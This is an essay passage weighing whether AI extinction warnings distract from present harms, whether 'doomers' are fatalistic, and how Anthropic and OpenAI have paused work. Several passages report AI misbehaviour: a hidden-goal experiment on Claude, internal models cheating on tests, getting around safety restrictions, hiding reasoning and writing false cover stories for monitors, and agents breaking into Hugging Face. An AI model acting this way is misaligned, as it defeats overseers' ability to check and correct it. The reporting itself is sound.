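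The distraction argument also doesn't establish whether the warnings are true, which Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, treats as the central issue. Häggström, a mathematician who admits to being mostly on the safety side, quotes the AI critic Meredith Whittaker calling existential risk a "ghost story". If Whittaker is right, there is a strong case for moving resources elsewhere, but if the danger is real, giving other problems somewhat less attention could be justified. Critics who make the distraction argument therefore also need the sceptical arguments about AI takeover, unless their complaint is only that companies exploit the fear.

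### Does the public worry less about present harms?

The best evidence on public opinion comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). It reports three online survey experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants. All participants in the first and third experiments were American, and half of those in the second were British.

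One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in how they were written. The participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

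The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
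| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms, if they happened | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading about extinction made people somewhat more worried about it but didn't reliably make them less worried about anything else. In the first study, it also made them think AI was more capable of immediate harms. The only possible sign of distraction was the −0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051). The larger third study, which Hoes and Gilardi ran partly to check such results, found a small change in the opposite direction. In every group of the third study, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

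Some people in AI safety have overstated these results. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments and says the common claim that such warnings are a distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich announcement that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present ones.

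The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people less concerned about bias. They provide little evidence about institutions. A participant could give every danger a high rating, but a committee with time for one hearing, or a foundation with a fixed budget, has to choose. Participants also read a handful of headlines once, not years of coverage. And if an editor runs a story about extinction instead of one about a biased hiring system, readers never see the second story. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the result weighs against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulation.

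Public opinion has probably also changed since 2024. The Nation quotes a finding by the data scientist David Shor that 64% of voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Warnings of extinction may compete more strongly with present harms for attention now than when Hoes and Gilardi did their fieldwork.

Before the summer of 2026, extinction seemed a weak campaign message. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that campaigns built on existential risk had failed to mobilise people for long, while messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern about AI. If so, even campaigners who care only about extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

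### Has money moved away?

Nobody seems to have traced grants closely enough to show whether AI safety has taken money from AI ethics. Häggström reports that, by various measures, attention and resources for AI ethics grew substantially during the rest of 2023, after the pause letter and the statement on extinction. That doesn't show that the warnings helped, because GPT-4 came out at about the same time and raised interest in all AI topics.

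Conference papers give a rough idea of where researchers' effort goes. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, had a language model classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282, or from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%, and overtook ethics papers. But ethics papers also rose, from 318 to 1,213, and their share of the fast-growing total went from 4.6% to 6.0%.

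A defender of the distraction argument could reply that ethics might have grown much faster if safety had not attracted so many students and so much money. Counts of papers can't rule that out, but they do rule out the simplest version of the argument, in which one field grew by shrinking the other.

### How much "AI safety" is about extinction?

Very little of this published safety research deals directly with the catastrophes in the news. Silva and Oduro counted 2,182 safety papers over the six years, and about 72% were on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training methods for alignment. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling untrustworthy AI, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk.

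That figure understates the community's interest in catastrophe. Silva and Oduro counted each paper under one main topic, and a researcher who studies interpretability because they fear an AI takeover may not mention takeover in the abstract. Silva and Oduro also left out workshops, preprints and company reports, where safety researchers publish much of their work on these subjects.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, in *AI Safety for Everyone* and found a field even more focused on ordinary problems. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails when its input is slightly corrupted, and the second largest dealt with lack of monitoring. Existential risk appeared in a few papers within the smallest of the eight categories, "undesirable behavior".

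The review concludes that AI safety is a natural extension of existing safety engineering for aircraft and medicines. This is true of much research called AI safety, but the review's method made that conclusion likely. Its search for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" brought in many engineers with no ties to LessWrong, and it left out the forums where the community does much of its thinking. The search also ended in November 2023. The review is therefore better evidence about how researchers use the term "AI safety" than about the people critics call doomers.

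Funding for "AI safety" often pays for work on whether today's systems behave reliably, but that isn't the same as funding AI ethics. In Silva and Oduro's data, 78% of ethics papers mentioned some harm that AI does to people or social groups, compared with 11% of safety papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

Those last two numbers partly reflect how Silva and Oduro sorted the papers. They told the model to count work on social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem for advanced models, so most papers about race had little chance of being counted as safety. They acknowledge this and also report a measure that depends less on the sorting. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the harm in the vocabulary of safety.

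### Do the two fields work apart?

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship in 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. A chain of at most five co-authorships linked 16.9% of pairs consisting of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

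The fields are further apart than chance would predict, but "schism", the paper's word, is too strong. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had work that matched keywords from both fields. This may exaggerate the overlap, since one stray keyword could get an author counted as "mixed", but the result would be surprising if the two communities never met.

The paper also warns that contact between the fields depends on a few well-connected people. The top 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest co-authorship paths between the fields, compared with 52.9% when the field labels were shuffled. Most of this dependence therefore reflects a general pattern in co-authorship, where a few prolific people connect everyone else.

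Separation isn't evidence of distraction in any case. Two groups that seldom write together can both grow, as these did.

### Do lawmakers neglect present harms?

Swoboda and colleagues thought the evidence went against the claim that warning of extinction draws attention away from present harms. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs.

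Later events have weakened their examples. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and later that year Newsom signed SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risks. New York also passed a law on safety frameworks for the most advanced models. Politicians now write laws about the dangers the community worries about, but a state can also pass laws on present harms, as California has. To show neglect, a critic would need to find bills on bias or surveillance that failed because legislators were occupied with extinction risk.

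*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out catastrophe. The article also objects that neither side's list of harms reflects the experience of poorer countries, and gives misinformation in Kenya as an example.

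Others have moved the opposite way. Senator Bernie Sanders, a critic of technology companies, hosted a panel called "The Existential Threat of AI". Bender and Hanna (2026) treated it as part of his "descent into doomerism" in their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*. The left has no settled view on this. A month before it ran the article about Lavender, The Nation published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, which told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

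Critics also disagree about what the companies gain. Gebru says they use talk of superintelligence to avoid regulation, while David Sacks accuses Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulation that would shut out competitors. Each calls the alleged tactic "regulatory capture". A company could try each tactic on different laws, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

Companies' own rules are a better example of present harms getting less attention. Silva and Oduro point out that most developers' frameworks for advanced models set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for racial discrimination. A finding that a model disadvantages Black applicants for jobs or housing would not trigger the safeguards in those frameworks. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. NVIDIA's framework requires an independent ethics committee to review "unlawful discrimination at scale".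 The other companies might deal with discrimination under another policy, but they have not made the same public commitment to act.

### What each side holds against the other

Bristow and colleagues list grievances on both sides but warn that the two camps are partly caricatures. People in AI ethics see the safety community as an elite that recruits students, places sympathetic people in government and presents its own priorities as humanity's. Some of them lost jobs or struggled to get funding after raising problems that companies now claim to care about. They remember safety researchers dismissing their subjects as "pet issues".

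People in AI safety complain that their critics answer arguments with insults, calling their concern a fetish or a religion and language models "spicy autocorrect". To them, working only on algorithmic bias can look like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. They particularly resent the charge, which Silva and Oduro repeat from Gebru and Émile Torres, that their movement's ideas descend from eugenics. They usually answer that the charge lumps together several different philosophies, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. That is a fair reply on whether the danger is real, but it doesn't address the suspicion that a narrow group will overlook harms its members never suffer.

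Häggström expected each side to tell the other to be quiet, but found that such demands came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. The side that feels ignored naturally complains more about attention, so this doesn't show which side is being unreasonable. Safety advocates have also given AI ethicists reason to complain. In 2023, when asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute answered that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

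Selective quotation makes this dispute worse. Silva and Oduro quote Geoffrey Hinton as saying that superintelligent machines are a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. Häggström gives the rest of the sentence: "even though bias and discrimination are happening now and need to be confronted urgently".

### Shared remedies

Bristow and colleagues trace much of the quarrel to a single disagreement over how likely AI is to escape human control. Despite this, both camps distrust AI companies, want regulation and impact assessments, and blame competition for careless releases.

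*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harm AI already does to society can make other existential risks worse. Disinformation that destroys trust in health authorities, for example, would make an engineered pandemic harder to contain. The paper proposes mechanisms but doesn't estimate how large their effects are, so it can't show that fighting disinformation is an efficient way to prevent extinction. Still, it gives someone who cares only about extinction a reason not to ignore disinformation.

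Roytburg and Miller suggest testing for both kinds of harm at once. A test could require a model to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards) and also to treat different groups fairly. Auditors looking for bias could use the interpretability tools that safety researchers have developed.

Joint tests would also catch cases where fixing one problem causes the other. Silva and Oduro cite several papers which found that toxicity filters and alignment training harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. A company that checked only what its filters let through would miss the harmless speech they block.

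## Do they act as though catastrophe cannot be prevented?

People who ask for new laws and better tests presumably think these could help. But some of the best-known doomers have talked as if nothing could help, which fits the dictionary definition of a doomer.

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post announcing a new MIRI strategy, "Death with Dignity". He thought humanity was very likely doomed, because alignment was extremely hard and nobody had a plan that could plausibly work. He thought it was hard to stay motivated when doubling the chance of survival only took it "from 0% to 0%", so he suggested that people try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

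Because of the date, readers could hope that Yudkowsky was joking. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, the safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish (2022) wrote that he thought the part about MIRI announcing a strategy might be a joke, but that he had heard Yudkowsky say most of the rest on other days.

Yudkowsky defined dignity as the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. A 0.1% chance of survival means odds of 1 to 999. Raising the chance to 0.2% roughly doubles the odds, as does raising it from 50% to 67%, so both count as the same gain in dignity. Ten doublings would take humanity from 0.1% to about even odds. Yudkowsky accepted that enough dignity would mean survival, but told readers not to get their hopes up.

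On this definition, whatever makes survival more likely also adds dignity, so Yudkowsky was telling people to keep working. Ladish would have recommended the same strategy and objected only to the name, since "dying with dignity" usually means accepting death. A leading alignment researcher had told him that hearing Yudkowsky constantly say every plan would fail had hurt their motivation. The post is therefore poor evidence that Yudkowsky had given up, but the way he talked may have contributed to other people giving up.

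Ladish preferred "play to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A losing player can work out which cards, called "outs", might still save the game, and play to take advantage of them. Commenters objected that a card player knows what is in the deck, whereas nobody knows which plans could save humanity, so somebody might bet everything on a bad one.

### Giving up on alignment, but not on survival

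MIRI's next steps look more like a change of plan than surrender. MIRI (2024) reported in its April newsletter that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments. Its new priorities were public communication and policy.

In the strategy update behind that newsletter, MIRI thought it very unlikely that the field's research would progress quickly enough to prevent extinction. But Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, saw "a glimmer of hope" in how much more seriously policymakers and others had taken the danger since ChatGPT came out. MIRI planned to work for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better.

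Yudkowsky and Soares hoped to use the extra time to make people intelligent enough to solve alignment, perhaps by copying human minds into computers. A commenter replied that such copying was probably many decades away and extremely dangerous AI only a few years away. Another predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would put people off technical research. The plan may be a very long shot, but people who thought extinction was certain would have no reason to pursue it.

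*The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), an article in The Atlantic, described the doomers as "tilting closer and closer to a sort of fatalism". Soares told Wong that "we've run out of time" to put good enough technical safeguards in place, and that he now focused more on raising awareness than on research. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that people were two years away from something they could lose control over, and that AI companies "still have no plan" to prevent that.

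Soares was repeating what MIRI had already written about alignment. He also said that talking about seat belts is silly when a car is heading for a cliff. But the driver can still brake, and MIRI's proposed treaty is meant to make the companies do so.

MIT Technology Review's interviews came out four months later, in December 2025. According to Obsolete, most interviewees expected dangerous AI slightly later than they had a year before. Ladish's reaction was "Thank God we have more time." Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, thought AI policy was getting worse. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that even if AGI were 30 years away, many people should be working on the problem. Geoffrey Hinton had recently been in China, where he tried to make sure the Communist Party's secretary in Shanghai understood the danger.

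None of this sounds like resignation, but the interviews were bound to miss some fatalists. Anyone who had decided that nothing could help would probably have left the field, and a reporter looking for its leading figures wouldn't have called them. The poll at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security has the same weakness. Its median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment this century was 25%, which implies that the typical attendee expected humanity to avoid both.

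### Why do people who fear AI build it?

Critics find the doomers' fear harder to believe because so many doomers have helped AI companies. Émile Torres argues in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* that no group has done more than the doomers to speed up the race to AGI. In 2006 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the promise and dangers of advanced AI. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010, shortly before they co-founded DeepMind. Afterwards Hassabis asked Peter Thiel, who had also co-founded the conference, for money, and Thiel gave him $1.85 million.

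The pattern continued with later companies. OpenAI's founders came together after a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, as Landau-Taylor recounts. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who calls AI by far the biggest risk of the century, led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. From 2015 effective altruist leaders invited AI companies to recruit at their conferences, and many doomers turned against the practice only in 2022. Altman wrote in 2023, partly as a tease, that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

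Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he asked two leading Rationalists, one of them the head of MIRI, whether publicity about AI risk might inspire people to build AI faster. He says both thought it entirely plausible, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh this risk. Leading doomers have since said they regret helping to launch AI companies.

This history is damaging, but Torres goes too far in suggesting that without the doomers "there probably wouldn't be an AGI race right now at all". Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and neural networks had already attracted large investments because they worked. The doomers probably made the race start sooner and supplied it with talented people, but someone else would likely have started one without them.

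Companies founded by people worried about AI catastrophe give two main reasons for building AI. One is that safety research needs advanced models to study. In 2023 Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described Hubinger's plan at Anthropic to give a version of Claude a secret goal, using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. His team would then apply the usual safety training and see whether the goal survived, an experiment that requires a model advanced enough to hide a goal.

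The other reason is that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, so it should be someone careful. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He argued that authoritarian states must not build it first, that AI offers great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed people could build AI safely.

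Amodei is therefore hopeful about surviving AI but close to fatalistic about whether people could halt it, while MIRI takes nearly the opposite view. Believing that nobody can stop the race can also help make that true, because a company that expects its rivals to carry on has a reason to carry on too.

Some people who share Anthropic's fears reject its reasoning. The podcaster Liron Shapira accepts that its staff are sincere but thinks their work makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build AI, as Albergotti (2025) reports in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, thinks that Anthropic is well placed to work on the problem but that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

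In 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Critics quoted by The AI Daily Brief asked why the industry needed the government to stop work that companies could stop themselves. A company that stopped alone might fall behind, which explains the request, but a company can still slow down somewhat without waiting for a treaty.

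### Are the warnings marketing?

A more cynical explanation is that the companies don't believe their own warnings. David Sacks makes a version of this charge when he says Anthropic spreads fear to win favourable regulation. Albergotti, who has long covered technology companies, judged that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". When Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing AI in June 2026, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

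Marketing can't explain the whole community's warnings, because MIRI and most academics have no AI model to sell. AI companies do, but at least one has delayed a release to check a safety concern. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that the forthcoming Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. He was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, and competitors were about to release new models. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, he delayed the release for almost a week of tests, which showed that the model was less capable than the staff had feared.

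A week is a small sacrifice, and three months later Anthropic acted less cautiously. In 2023 it had promised to define its next level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3, including the tests that would give warning of the new level. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company then released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without publishing those tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a later version had changed how the levels worked. Revising the policy may be reasonable, but a promise gives less assurance if the company can change it before it becomes inconvenient.

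OpenAI has also slowed down. It paused training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). In September 2026 it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, KTVU reports in *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns for safety*. Both decisions followed embarrassing incidents, so OpenAI may have been protecting its reputation as well as the public.

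### What the six-week delay cost

On November 30, 2026, Amodei described the pause on general release and announced that Anthropic would start training its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. The company would use the time to improve alignment and protect the model's weights from theft, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision.

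He called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up almost half of it.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the best case that the announcement was marketing. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one, and Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough. The company had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its stock market debut, so the products it was selling that quarter arrived on time. It had also already told investors, in its October 26 share prospectus, about a delay of more than a month.

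The prospectus is better evidence for Anthropic than for its critics. It listed the delay among the risks, next to a warning that safety measures could slow the company relative to its competitors and reduce revenue. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and a company that wanted only good publicity would have had little reason to tell investors that the delay could hurt the business. Even the Tech Trenches article accepts that Anthropic probably postponed something.

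The share price doesn't show whether investors expected the delay to hurt Anthropic. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but the index company MSCI was adding them to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy them whatever they thought of Amodei's essay.

The benefit to everyone else may be tiny. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 6% of six weeks. Other companies could keep working during the delay, and Anthropic was moving quickly. METR had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before.

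The delay is therefore reasonable evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe some of what they say, but very weak evidence that they are making the world safer. A precaution can set a company back while doing almost nothing for anyone else. The delay might do more good if it gave Anthropic time to fix a serious fault, or if competitors copied it, but an estimate of lost days doesn't measure either effect.

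Amodei also promised that Anthropic would not use a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable during the first 14 days after training it. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already told Fortune (2026) that earlier changes in pace were a good first step but "ad hoc". He wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify across all the leading companies.

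### Staff who want to stop

Six days before Amodei's announcement, Axios reported on the arguments inside Anthropic and OpenAI, citing more than two dozen people familiar with them. Many employees doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

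The sources said that companies reward models for passing tests, and that more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting around safety restrictions. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch this. But Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026) reports that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher told Axios that if companies kept making models smarter than people, the models would "be able to trick us successfully".

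Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a middle course in which companies would offer some of the models' abilities through business and scientific products without releasing the full models. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This is a strong objection if the danger is loss of control, because a model can escape from the company's computers before any customer uses it. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

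The accounts are anonymous, and summaries of the report don't give the number of sources who wanted to stop training. Still, the accounts are hard to explain as marketing, because Anthropic had gone public only five days earlier and employees with shares had little to gain from telling investors that its best products might be impossible to control.

These employees were not fatalists either. Those who wanted to halt training evidently believed that halting would help. Hubinger had written in September that "if we are to survive, we must pace the frontier", which is alarming but assumes that survival is possible. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* does report that some staff were pessimistic about their own executives and feared they would put profit before safety. Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible"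 for Congress to wait until the following year to act.

### Does the talk incite violence?

In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Shapira, who discussed the attack on his podcast within days, said the suspect had joined the chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, and had posted about 30 messages there. He also mentioned a second incident, in which somebody fired a gun at or near the house.

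Shapira is not a neutral witness, because he belongs to PauseAI, and he was speaking from memory. He recalled that the suspect had written something about taking matters into his own hands, and that other members had clearly told the suspect this was not what they did. Shapira condemned both attacks as "extremely unacceptable". If his account is right, the suspect supported the group's aims and took part in its discussions, but the group rejected violence when he raised it.

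Critics nevertheless blamed the movement's rhetoric, especially an article Yudkowsky wrote for Time in March 2023. He called for an international treaty to stop the training of the most powerful AI, and said governments should be willing to enforce it with airstrikes on data centres that broke the rules. The investor Marc Andreessen cited the word "airstrikes" as proof that the movement was violent. Steven Balik, a short seller who debated Shapira after the attack, called Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist" but thought he was mostly "full of hot air".

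Shapira answered that a treaty means little if nobody will enforce it. Governments back many laws and agreements with force, and supporting that use of force is different from urging a private citizen to attack somebody's home. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war, so a reader can think Yudkowsky's proposal reckless without calling it incitement.

The accusation would be stronger without the airstrikes. Someone who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone, and that no government will stop them, might conclude that violence is justified. Fatalism increases this danger, because a person who still hopes for a treaty can see that an attack would discredit the people working for one.

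Members of the community had recognised the problem by 2022. *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds*, a summary of Yudkowsky's post, includes his warning against rash acts that most people would consider wrong. Ladish wrote that most violent plans were stupid and unlikely to work, but a commenter pointed out that doing great damage is much easier than solving alignment, so a few people who drew the wrong conclusion would be enough to do it. Somebody replied that such people tend to be incompetent and gave Aum Shinrikyo as an example, though the cult still killed people.

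None of this makes it wrong to warn of extinction. If the danger is real, people need to hear about it, and a rule against frightening claims would also block accurate warnings about wars and epidemics. But people who give these warnings can choose to say their opponents are mistaken rather than call them murderers.

### The argument over enmity

The LessWrong post *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* criticises safety activists for encouraging hatred between groups. Its author thinks that people who expect an opponent to destroy them are less likely to seek a bargain and more likely to fight, and that such conflicts could themselves end in catastrophe. The main example is a message Yudkowsky addressed on X to Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, claiming that the leaders of AI companies would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. The author was most troubled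 that hardly anyone had objected.

Some commenters defended Yudkowsky. One thought he was warning political leaders in general about companies that already treated them as opponents, and added that people are worse off if they don't know who their enemies are. Another argued that anyone who insists on building something likely to destroy humanity is an enemy with whom no compromise is possible. A third said that nobody would believe a campaigner who claimed to fear extinction but was too polite to blame the people causing it.

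Others worried that people on LessWrong had become too ready to call someone evil for estimating a risk differently. They argued that a researcher who is called a murderer may stop listening, or decide he has no good reputation left to protect. One commenter suggested condemning what people do without calling them bad people, and another offered to talk kindly with anyone working to make AI more capable and explain why they should stop.

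The case for restraint got stronger during 2026. By November, some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for a halt to training, and campaigners who treat everyone at those companies as an enemy will find it harder to work with these employees.
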